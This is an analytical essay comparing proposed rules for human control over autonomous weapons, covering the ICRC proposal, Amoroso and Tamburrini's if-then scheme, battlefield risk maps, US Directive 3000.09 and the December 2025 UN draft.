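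Designers could make cheating harder by building a fuse that arms only after receiving a coded authorisation for one target, and a sealed recorder that stores the authorisation and the image the operator saw. Investigators could then check whether a person had approved a disputed strike. But the state that fired the weapon would usually hold the records, the munition normally destroys itself, and a military willing to break the rule could replace the fuse.

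A dispute over Libya shows how hard it can be to tell whether a weapon selected its own targets. Chengeta's *Is the Convention on Conventional Weapons the appropriate framework* quotes a 2021 report in which a UN panel of experts said that weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted down combatants and were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The manufacturer denied that its technology had got that far and said that a human should always be involved. The panel's wording doesn't settle the matter, because a munition homing on a person chosen by an operator also needs no connection at the end of its flight.

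The same essay notes that the convention under which states negotiate in Geneva deals with armed conflict, but police forces and counterterrorism units could use autonomous weapons too. A treaty limited to war would leave the same munition lawful in some other settings, giving a state one more explanation for having it.

Outsiders can't easily check the limits of a box or the alertness of a supervisor, so difficult enforcement is not a reason to prefer either of the other policies. Denied autonomy even has an advantage, because a weapon with no means of receiving a person's choice, either before launch or in flight, cannot comply, and inspectors might be able to establish that from its hardware. Its disadvantage is that it forbids something armies may badly want when their radios fail, so they are more tempted to keep a hidden autonomous mode.

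### A race in speed

Fear of hidden modes could push states into building autonomous weapons they would otherwise do without. In 2015 Scharre gave this as one of three reasons countries might want them, alongside speed and lost communications. ICRAC had made a related prediction in 2014, that once some states had autonomous weapons, others would quickly develop counter-weapons, and that nobody could predict how the competing systems would interact.

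Scharre compared the danger of opposing autonomous weapons reacting to each other to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An automated sale interacted with high-speed trading programs, and the market lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. In a "flash war", one side's weapons might misread a movement and attack, and the other side's might fire back before anyone understood what had started it. Neither side could test beforehand how the two systems would interact, because rivals won't share their software.

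Preventing unintended escalation is probably the best argument for a general ban, because it doesn't depend on whether any single attack is lawful. Two militaries could each use well-designed boxes and still set off a chain of attacks that neither intended. If a person has to choose every target, each round of retaliation takes at least as long as a human decision, and someone has a chance to stop. Supervision offers less protection because it lets states keep building faster weapons while a person nominally watches them.

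A denied-autonomy rule can exempt missile defence without losing this benefit. A gun that shoots only at incoming missiles stops firing when the missiles stop coming. The danger would return if the exemption also covered automatic strikes on the launchers, because the enemy's machines might classify those strikes as a new attack.

The benefit depends on both sides obeying. A state that adopts the rule alone accepts slower attacks and more failed missions, while its opponent's weapons remain as fast as ever. Chengeta argues that countries should make the right law even if the great powers refuse to join. That is reasonable for a law meant to protect dignity, since each state can at least stop its own machines from choosing whom to kill. Such a law does much less to prevent a race between powers that stay outside the treaty.

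### When software writes the list

States that obey the rule can still compete to make human decisions faster. The obvious method is to have software find the targets and people choose among them, which level 2 permits. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Israel's Lavender and the American Project Maven among deployed command systems that support targeting. They warn that advisory software can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out, and that a definition restricted to autonomous weapons may miss such software.

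A machine's error can then become a lawful-looking order once a person acts on it. Suppose the software learned to recognise military vehicles in forests and an army uses it in a desert. It puts a water lorry on the list as a missile launcher. An officer selects the lorry, a pilot marks it and a missile homes on it. A person chose the target at every stage where the rule requires it, but the mistake began in the machine and nobody had independent evidence against it. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some officers would catch the mistake and others would not.

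The officer also cannot see which targets the software left off the list. If it omits an isolated radar, the officer may choose one beside a clinic without knowing there was a safer alternative, which the law would have required them to choose.

How much protection a human choice gives depends on the number of suggestions. In an invented example, an officer works eight hours a day with software that is wrong about one suggestion in ten. With half an hour for each, the officer can examine 16 a day and catches nine out of ten errors, which leaves about one wrong attack a week. If commanders ask for 100 a day, the officer has less than five minutes for each and catches only three errors in ten. Wrong attacks rise to seven a day, more than forty times as many, because two increases multiply: the software makes about six times as many suggestions, and the hurried officer misses seven times as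 large a share of the errors.

At that pace, the difference between levels 2 and 3 can disappear. An officer with one missile and ten suggestions has to compare the targets and reject nine. If the officer has ten missiles and headquarters expects all ten strikes, the officer decides little except the order and is in practice approving the machine's selections. A ban could still allow this arrangement because the software doesn't control a weapon.

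*Programmed to Obey* (Shany 2025) considers how far the case for regulating autonomous weapons extends to other military AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose closer oversight of both. Their proposal covers any system that needs machine learning to work, carries risks specific to machine learning, and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice. This would bring target lists under review without forbidding them.

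To keep denied autonomy from existing in name only, states would need a rule about the officer's work as well as the weapon's. It could require the officer to identify each target from evidence other than the software's label and to record that evidence before the attack. The officer in the example would then return to roughly 16 targets a day, and the army would lose most of the speed it bought the software for.

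## Rules that vary the control with the mission

A naval gun that fires only at incoming missiles poses different dangers from a munition that searches farmland for lorries. Boxed, supervised and denied autonomy would each put both weapons under the same rule, so Amoroso and Tamburrini reject all three. They would instead start from denied autonomy and relax it for particular weapons and uses, but only where states agree that less control is enough.

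### If-then rules and the default

Each of their rules has an "if" part, which describes the weapon and its mission, and a "then" part, which sets a control level from 1 to 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini put the conditions under three headings:

- **What the weapon is for:** whether it attacks or defends, whether staff planned for the target in advance, and whether the target is a person, an object with people in it or an empty object.
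- **Where it operates:** how predictable the place is, and whether civilians, friendly troops or the enemy's own autonomous machines are there.
- **How it works:** how it senses and processes information, and especially whether it loiters, learns or coordinates with others in a swarm.

In one example, if a weapon defends only against objects and its surroundings are sufficiently "structured", an operator must supervise it and be able to override its choices. Structured surroundings are predictable, such as the high seas or a desert without civilians.

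The laws of war already contain a rule that depends on place. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 report for ICRAC, cites the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons. The protocol forbids dropping incendiary bombs from aircraft on a military target inside a concentration of civilians, but doesn't ban them everywhere.

If no agreed exception covers a weapon and its use, a person must choose every target, at level 1 or 2. This default matters more than any single rule because it covers cases nobody foresaw. A state that invents a new kind of weapon has to persuade other states before it can let the weapon select targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the approach "prudential". People keep choosing the targets when states disagree about whether looser control would still prevent gross errors, keep someone answerable and leave decisions about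 life to moral agents.

The scheme may be stricter than denied autonomy in one respect. The 2019 report also requires a weapon to present its information in a form people can understand and to give reasons for the targets it suggests. It says that most deep neural networks could do neither, and that a weapon that fails these conditions is incompatible with meaningful human control. Denied autonomy permits software that only lists targets for an officer, but such software could fail the report's conditions if it cannot explain its list.

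### Three kinds of exception

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require only a human veto over purely defensive weapons that fire only at objects, such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS. If a person had to select each incoming rocket as a target, the people these weapons protect would be in serious danger. Their 2020 review extends the exception to systems that protect vehicles, such as Trophy, but not in places crowded with civilians. A tank crew would therefore have to switch off Trophy's supervised mode on entering a busy town, even if the crew expected rockets there. The rule protects bystanders by putting the crew at greater risk, which is defensible, but an army is unlikely to accept it readily.

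This exception for Trophy is justified by its narrow range of targets rather than by human supervision, because a veto is nearly useless against a rocket that arrives within a second. The 2019 report acknowledges that some defences have to respond faster than a person can follow. For these it suggests a display that colours each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile, to alert the operator to possible changes. The colours would appear too late to stop the first shot, but they might prompt a crew to switch the system off before the next one.

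Approval (level 3) would be enough for an attack on a target that staff knew of and had located in advance. It would also be enough for an attack in a structured place, even if the target had people in it. The operator would check for late changes, such as a crew that has surrendered.

The 2020 review allows approval only when the radio link is too weak for an operator to choose among targets. The 2021 article drops this condition. The earlier version is better, because the review warns that approval gives little protection against automation bias. If the link can carry pictures of ten vehicles, the operator has little reason to approve a single picture instead of choosing among all ten.

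Loitering, learning and swarming, by contrast, count in favour of levels 1 and 2 because they make a weapon harder to predict. The 2019 report says states should "always" treat them as a "compelling factor", whereas the 2021 article says only "in principle". Neither explains what happens when a weapon with one of these features also falls under an exception. Suppose a swarm of small interceptor drones defends a ship against missiles. The exception for defence allows a veto, while the warning about swarms favours having a person choose every target, which would defeat the swarm's purpose. A treaty would have to specify which takes precedence. The reasoning behind the default favours the stricter level unless states have exempted that particular swarm.

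The 2019 report calls for exceptions for specific types and models of weapon, not for broad classes. It denies one to Brimstone's search mode. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this mode a borderline case, but they think the missile, not the crew, makes the targeting decision. That is a strict judgment of a search that can last about twenty seconds, and it makes it hard to say which weapons would qualify for the exception they allow for very tight boxes.

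### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended new binding rules that also vary with the weapon and its use. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force to people. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within limits on their targets (for example, only objects that are military by nature), on the time, area and scale of their use, and on their use where civilians are present. Somebody would also have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

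The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a statement about the recommendations, describes them as in line with current military practice. That should make them easier for armies to accept, since most armies don't yet do what the recommendations would rule out.

In the ICRC's later position paper, the main examples of weapons it would count as unpredictable are those whose software keeps learning after activation, and some swarms. The ICRC also wants a limit on how many attacks a weapon can make in one operation, and a new legal review whenever a software change alters how the weapon selects or engages targets.

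It gives a practical reason for treating people differently from objects. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one can produce much the same sensor readings, and a person's legal status can change within seconds, while a tank remains a military object. The 1997 ban on mines makes a similar distinction, covering mines that a person sets off but not those meant for vehicles.

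Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the ICRC's 2021 proposal as denied autonomy for attacks on people and supervised autonomy for attacks on objects, but neither description quite fits. The ban on attacking people applies only to autonomous weapons, so it would not cover a weapon that picks out a soldier and waits for an operator's approval. For attacks on objects, the later paper would let a weapon operate alone when supervision is not feasible, provided it can destroy or neutralise itself, which is a strict form of boxed autonomy.

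The larger difference concerns weapons that nobody foresaw. Under the ICRC's rules, a new weapon that is predictable and attacks only military objects is lawful from the start, provided its users respect the limits. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, a person must choose its targets until states agree otherwise. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this default gives other countries a legal tool against a state that deploys such a weapon on its own authority.

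### Battlefield risk maps

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, the president of the American Society for AI, proposes tying a weapon's autonomy to its location. The Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point published the paper, but the views are Carey's own. He argues that the war in Ukraine has made the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack "effectively dead". Approval needs a working link, time and an attentive operator. Ukraine's drone commander describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal, and jamming there routinely cuts the link.

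This evidence doesn't fully support such a strong claim. Carey notes that the human contribution often ends when a drone locks on, hundreds of metres from its target, but the pilot may already have chosen that target. Carey also concedes that fibre-optic drones keep their link to the pilot. The problem is real for drones that lose contact before anyone has found a target.

Carey wants commanders to make two decisions that they can still make at human speed. The first is to choose a program, meaning the classes of target a weapon may attack, the rules it follows and how much autonomy it has. Crews of American warships with the Aegis combat system already do something similar when they select a set of instructions for the threats they expect, rather than approving every interception. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has suggested that commanders could also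 set the weight a machine gives to each item on a law-of-war checklist, with a log recording who set it.

A drone may fly over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy territory in one flight, so a single program is not enough. The second decision is therefore to divide the battlefield into cells. The commander gives each cell a risk rating, a limit on autonomy and a period during which the limit applies. Each weapon also has a certified rating. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitable weapon may attack a defined class of target on its own. In a cell with a hospital, only a weapon with a higher rating may do so, and a person must decide for any other weapon.

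The crew loads the map before launch, and the drone changes mode as it crosses lines on the map or as time passes. When a period expires, the drone drops to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new rating. If jamming makes the drone's position too uncertain for a cell, it should not have permission to operate autonomously there. Every rating has an author, a time and an expiry, so investigators can ask whether the commander rated the cell correctly and whether the weapon should have been certified.

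In effect, the map joins many operational boxes together and adds a test of the weapon's quality. The expiry and the named author are improvements on one large box. But Carey would let a sufficiently good weapon select targets on its own in the cell with the hospital, which neither the ICRC nor Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow. A high rating may show that a weapon recognises launchers reliably, but not that it can judge how many patients an attack would endanger.

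### One mission under six rules

Suppose an army is hunting a rocket launcher mounted on a lorry. Staff know the launcher's model but not its position. A loitering munition will search a square of 10 by 10 kilometres for three hours, with a village in one corner. The munition is rated to attack alone in low-risk cells but not in the village. Its radio link works about half the time. After 100 minutes, a convoy of families enters the square on a road that was empty at launch, and one of its lorries carries steel pipes that resemble launch tubes.

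| Rule | Who decides on an attack | When the link drops | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed autonomy | The commander sets the limits, and the munition picks the target | Nothing changes | The munition hits the pipe lorry, or hits the launcher beside the convoy |
| Supervised autonomy | The munition picks, and an operator can stop it | The attack goes ahead unless designers made the munition hold fire | Nobody can stop a wrong attack, or the operator trusts a wrong label |
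| Denied autonomy | An operator picks the target | The munition can finish an attack on a vehicle the operator picked, but cannot choose another | The launcher escapes, or the operator picks the pipe lorry |
| If-then rules | An operator picks, because no exception applies | As under denied autonomy | As under denied autonomy |
| Red Cross proposal | An operator must at least approve the target, because civilians are present | The munition may not attack a target nobody has approved | The launcher escapes, or the operator approves the pipe lorry |
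| Risk map | The munition picks in low-risk cells, and an operator decides elsewhere | The munition follows its stored map until the rating expires | The convoy drives into a cell that the map still rates as empty |

Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules give the same result here as denied autonomy because nobody has located the launcher, the area is not structured, and the munition loiters. The ICRC's proposal gives nearly the same result because of the village alone, even before the convoy appears. All three would protect the families better than the other rules when the link is down, but they may also let the launcher escape and fire at somebody else.

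The map's result depends on how long each rating lasts. With a single three-hour box, the convoy is exposed for the remaining 80 minutes of the search. If each rating lasts 30 minutes, the current one expires 20 minutes after the convoy arrives, which cuts the exposure by three quarters, provided somebody checks the cell again before renewing its rating. If staff load all six half-hour ratings before launch, the convoy is exposed for the full 80 minutes, as it is with the box.

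Real renewals depend on a working link. If the link has an even chance of working at each of the five renewals, all five will go through on time in only about 3 per cent of missions. In the others, the munition will spend part of its flight unable to attack alone. Carey offers the map as an answer to jamming, but the map's best safeguard against an outdated rating makes a jammed munition hold fire.

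If the same launcher were alone in an empty desert, the rules would lead to different results. Carey's map would let the munition attack by itself. The ICRC would also allow this, for a limited time and with an operator supervising if feasible, because a rocket launcher is military by nature. Amoroso and Tamburrini would want an operator to approve the attack, or to choose the target if loitering counts against the exception, partly because the launcher's crew might be surrendering. The ICRC's ban on targeting people does not cover crews inside military vehicles, but its general duty not to attack people who have surrendered does.

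### If states never agree on exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme requires states to agree on both the default and the exceptions to it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in a mandate for UN talks. According to Jurist, governments have yet to decide whether the text they draft by 2028 will be binding.

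If the parties deadlocked over the exceptions, the strict default would apply, but only to states that had already accepted it. Few states would accept it if it outlawed the automatic mode of their ships' guns until every other party, including their rivals, agreed to exempt them. A hostile government could block an exception for Iron Dome simply to weaken Israel.

The obvious remedy is to write the first exceptions into the treaty, so that a state knows before signing that it can keep Phalanx. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the chance to negotiate such exceptions will reduce opposition from governments that find a general ban too strict. Later exceptions could require a large majority instead of unanimity, but a state that feared losing a vote might then refuse to join.

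Supporters could also leave the UN convention and write a treaty among themselves, as they did for anti-personnel mines. Løvold raises this possibility, as do Amoroso and Tamburrini. Such a treaty would bind its members at once, but probably not the United States or Russia. As another fallback, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that each country apply the rules in its own weapons reviews. They give the 2012 American directive as a partial model, but point out that senior officials could override it.

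### Ratings that go out of date

The convoy shows that a cell's rating can become wrong, just as a commander's judgement about a box can. Carey accepts this, and says that keeping the ratings right as the battle moves "is the real work". If the 100 square kilometres contain 100 cells, and an officer needs two minutes to check each one, a full review takes 200 minutes. Repeating it every half hour would occupy nearly seven officers for one munition's search area. Cells of four square kilometres would cut this to fewer than two officers, if each cell still took two minutes, but a single farmhouse would then close four square kilometres instead of one.

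Carey expects AI to become better than people at rating cells, and would welcome maps that software drafts and people approve. That would save time, but it would also bring back automation bias. An officer who approves 100 ratings in half an hour has 18 seconds for each. If the software mistakes a refugee camp for an army depot, the officer may well approve the error, and every weapon using the map will then have the same error.

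Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules are less vulnerable to changes in the area, because most of them require someone to consider the target shortly before the attack. If states have classed a desert as empty and a family has since camped there, the operator who approves the strike may see the tents. The protection is weakest under their exception for defensive weapons, which relies mostly on how the place was classified. The ICRC would limit the area and duration of missions, since it expects changes to become more likely as both increase.

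### Following the rules in combat

Amoroso and Tamburrini's conditions could also overwhelm a soldier, because nobody under fire can look up the right combination. Just seven yes-or-no facts produce 128 combinations: whether the weapon is defensive, whether staff planned for the target, whether people are inside the target, whether civilians are nearby, and whether the weapon loiters, learns or swarms.

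Lawyers and staff can do most of this work before launch, however. The weapon's type determines whether it loiters, learns or swarms, and the mission order usually determines its purpose. From these they can work out the required level of control and give the crew a single instruction, such as "approve every target". The crew needs to know only the few exceptions that apply to its own weapon, because by default a person chooses the targets.

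Carey points out that armies already use maps to control force. They open and close "kill boxes", areas where aircraft may attack, and mark places where nobody may fire. A limit on autonomy would be marked on the same kind of map. Software could apply it without a soldier having to remember anything, as long as the drone can determine its location.

These rules are harder to apply when the mission changes. A ship's interceptor drones may begin by defending against missiles, with a person able to veto their attacks, and then receive an order to attack the boats that launched the missiles. The boats carry people and the purpose is no longer purely defensive, so a person has to choose the targets. A crew in the middle of a fight may not notice that the rule has changed. The safest design would lock the drones in defensive mode until an officer deliberately unlocked the attack mode and gave a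 fresh instruction about who picks the targets.

### Stretching the categories

All these schemes depend on terms that a government can interpret to suit itself. When the ICRC published its proposal, a specialist told Defense One (2021) to expect debate over what counts as an "unpredictable" weapon and what kind of human-machine interaction the rules require. A state could also call a patrolled strip of farmland "structured", or describe a strike on distant launchers as "defensive". Military doctrine classes some mobile launchers as deliberate targets before anyone has found them, so an army could claim the exception for planned attacks. A treaty should therefore use Amoroso and Tamburrini's narrower test, which requires staff to have located the target with reasonable certainty.

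Risk maps are even easier to skew, because the commander who rates a cell often wants to attack something in it. An army could reduce this temptation by having staff who play no part in the attack rate the cells. Carey relies more on investigation afterwards, which works only if the army is willing to investigate its own commanders.

Amoroso and Tamburrini have the best general reply, which is to make the state that wants an exception justify it. The state would have to tell the other parties which weapon it wants to exempt, propose the exact rule and give its ethical and legal reasons. An exception for one model of gun is also much harder to broaden than one for "defensive weapons", although a software update could still broaden it by changing what the gun can do. The ICRC demands a new review after such changes, which would help to address this problem.

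The 2019 report takes a further safeguard from Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who belong to ICRAC. States would keep a record of every engagement and hand it to a treaty organisation when there was enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. A government could still falsify the record, but one that only wanted to interpret "defensive" broadly would have to do so in writing, about a named weapon, and in front of other states that could object.

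## What governments and suppliers require in practice

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make a government justify each autonomous weapon to other governments. The American armed forces already have to justify many of theirs, but only to senior officials in their own department. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023, sets out the procedure. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, calls the 2012 version the world's first policy on such weapons.

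### A box with no maximum size

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that it limited only the time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

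This rule makes a box compulsory for American weapons that pick their own targets, but the size of the box depends on what the commander intends. A commander who wants a munition to search 200 square kilometres for nine hours can comply as fully as one who wants it to search a road for twenty seconds. The rule covers munitions that stray outside their limits, but not commanders who set those limits too wide.

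The limits on targets are looser still. Before approving a weapon for development, senior officials must verify that its design and intended use account for "risks to non-targets", but the directive sets no numerical limit on those risks. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which could matter more to civilians inside the box than anything else in the policy.

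### When an operator has chosen the target

The directive's extra reviews depend on whether a person or the machine selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 revision defined a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excluded a general class of targets or a model of tank. Scharre considers this definition the directive's most significant clarification. The definition matches Amoroso and Tamburrini's distinction between a line of tanks that an officer has found and any tank in an area.

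Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* applies the definition to a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of the sighting, an area of about 314 square kilometres, and the drones might not be able to tell it from any other tank. By then the swarm is in effect looking for a class of target, tanks, although the officer chose a specific group of them.

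The definition also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Just Security reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of the rules for using them. Chengeta's version of denied autonomy would instead forbid building the capability at all. The chair of the UN talks also put a different view on record in September, that a system's description depends on what it can do.

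### Supervision as a way round senior review

Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, the three decide again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that testers have tried it against realistic enemy countermeasures, and that operators understand its limits. A weapon needs new approval if its software, mission, surroundings or targets change substantially.

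The US Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this review. Applied to some familiar cases, its rules work out roughly as follows:

| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes on a tank a pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A munition that searches an area for any tank | Autonomous | Yes |
| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship from missiles | Operator-supervised | No |
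| The same gun defending an uncrewed ship | Operator-supervised | No |
| A sentry gun that fires at people unless a guard stops it | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| A sea mine | Outside the directive | No |

Supervision is therefore mainly a condition for avoiding senior review, and only for weapons that defend against objects. The exemption resembles the one Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow for purely defensive weapons, but it is wider in two ways. According to Scharre, the "materiel" targets it covers include aircraft and vehicles, which may have people inside. The 2023 version also dropped the 2012 requirement that people be near the weapon so that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. An exempt weapon can therefore have nobody nearby to shut it down, and so lack one of the main advantages of Phalanx on a crewed ship.

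The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It sets no minimum time for operators to decide, and the wording seems to allow some damage before they intervene. When the Jarrett's gun hit the Missouri with four rounds, a supervisor who stopped the gun after one second might have met the definition.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre notes that under the old wording several officials had to request a waiver together, whereas now any one of them can. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to use waivers sparingly and pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. Congress has since tightened its oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*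 (2026), the Pentagon must tell Congress about every waiver, report any change to the directive within 30 days, and, until the end of 2029, submit a yearly report on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human judgement here means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 American paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon.

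Horowitz notes that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive and that its drafters left it out on purpose. Senior officials still keep saying that the directive requires a human in the loop, while others in the Pentagon have believed that it bans autonomous weapons altogether, though Horowitz says it bans none. The Pentagon has also consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", arguing that it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

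Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile to show what the policy would allow. A commander authorises the use of force, and an operator launches the missile where jamming has cut communications. The missile then turns on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and attacks what it finds. Nobody can overrule it after launch. In Horowitz's view, people have still exercised judgement twice, and the commander remains accountable. An autonomous tank would probably need much closer oversight, because it would meet more varied objects and situations on the ground.

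The missile is an example of boxed autonomy, and the defence of it is close to Roorda's argument for control through planning. It works well for a missile that flies for a few minutes in airspace containing only military aircraft. But somebody exercises some judgement every time a commander knowingly launches a weapon, so the word "appropriate" has to separate good launches from careless ones, and officials largely settle what it means out of public view. (The missile also sits awkwardly with one of the AI principles in the directive, which calls for the ability to deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.)

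Outsiders therefore know more about the procedure than about its results. The directive allows an offensive fully autonomous weapon to go ahead if the officials approve it, so its text supports Horowitz's reading better than Just Security's, which is that the US military does not currently authorise any such weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 whether the United States had developed or was developing such weapons.

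### The update ordered in June 2026

All this describes the 2023 text, which may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have been made public by early December. The Pentagon must report changes to Congress rather than to the public, so a new version could take effect before the public sees it.

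The memorandum broadly aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Marine, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order (Gallego, 2026). He quoted its intention of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and doubted that 90 days was enough time to study the risks. He put six questions to the Pentagon, including how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory, and who was responsible for limiting harm to civilians.

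The letter's most original concern is deception. If an enemy tricked an American weapon into killing an ally's civilians, the United States could lose its bases in that country or permission to fly over it. Enemies would then have a reason to cause such mistakes, not just to hide from the weapon. The average error rate from a test range would be a poor measure of that danger.

### What the Senate committee would add

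The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing much of the directive into law. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes it, the committee's draft of the annual defence bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but attaches specific demands to it:

- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control.
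- The weapon must give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also forbid any use of autonomy or AI to decide on launching or detonating a nuclear weapon.

The committee's demand for supervision would be a real change from the directive, which allows an unsupervised weapon to enter service if senior officials approve it, but it would give the operator only a veto. Horowitz's missile might not meet the committee's requirement, because nobody can intervene after launch. Much would depend on whether the Pentagon could count a self-destruct timer as a "method of termination".

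If investigators had records of the data a munition used and the alerts its supervisor received, they could find out how often supervisors veto wrong attacks, which nobody outside the armed forces can do now. But the same draft encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The testing office that would have to ensure the weapons work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Congress had not finished the bill by early December, so none of these provisions was yet law.

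### New targeting doctrine and a new command

The directive governs which weapons the Pentagon may build and field, while targeting doctrine guides how staff choose what to attack. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon had revised this doctrine and expected AI to play a larger part in future. According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), humans initiate actions under present rules, but the doctrine foresees a possible shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The article adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' success with AI might also require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs said the changes followed several years of study.

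Life.ru and Sputnik are both Russian outlets, and Sputnik belongs to the state. They summarise an American report in translation, so their accounts are weak evidence for the exact wording. If the summary is right, the doctrine anticipates a move from attacks that people start to supervised autonomy. It would also mean that present doctrine is stricter than the directive, at least for planned targeting. (It can hardly describe a Phalanx in automatic mode.)

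The Pentagon is building an organisation to use such weapons in large numbers. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the command on 30 September. The command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027 and needs legislation from Congress. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January for nominating the commander. The memo adds that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

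The command's name is weak evidence of who will choose targets. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons in quantity, and many of those could be drones that a pilot steers. But large numbers make human control harder to maintain. An operator who needs 20 seconds to judge each alert can handle at most 180 an hour. A force that launches thousands of drones has to train many operators, accept a slower pace or let the drones attack without approval.

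### The draft rules in Geneva

The UN expert group's draft of December 2025 resembles a detailed version of boxed autonomy. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states should also limit what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. They should confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission limits, for instance by learning during the mission.

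The limit on the number of attacks is a useful addition to those on period, area and profile, because a weapon that can strike only once does less harm when its software is wrong than one that repeats the mistake twenty times. American policy contains no such limit, although a commander may set one.

Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both. A Harpy that destroys itself at the end of its search could meet this condition without anyone supervising it. States should also reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft includes no method for doing so.

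The American rules and the draft are closer than the quarrel in Geneva might suggest:

| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's text | UN draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and area | Must match the commander's intentions | Would write the directive's review into law | States should limit both, and the number of attacks |
| Ability to intervene | Mainly a condition for skipping senior review | Required | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |
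| Approval of each attack | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Legal force | Binds the Pentagon, which can waive the review | Not yet law | None |

The draft has since changed. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's final session, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that, according to diplomats, American and Russian opposition might prevent any agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus that day, its chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, called it "an important step", according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, called the report heavily watered down.

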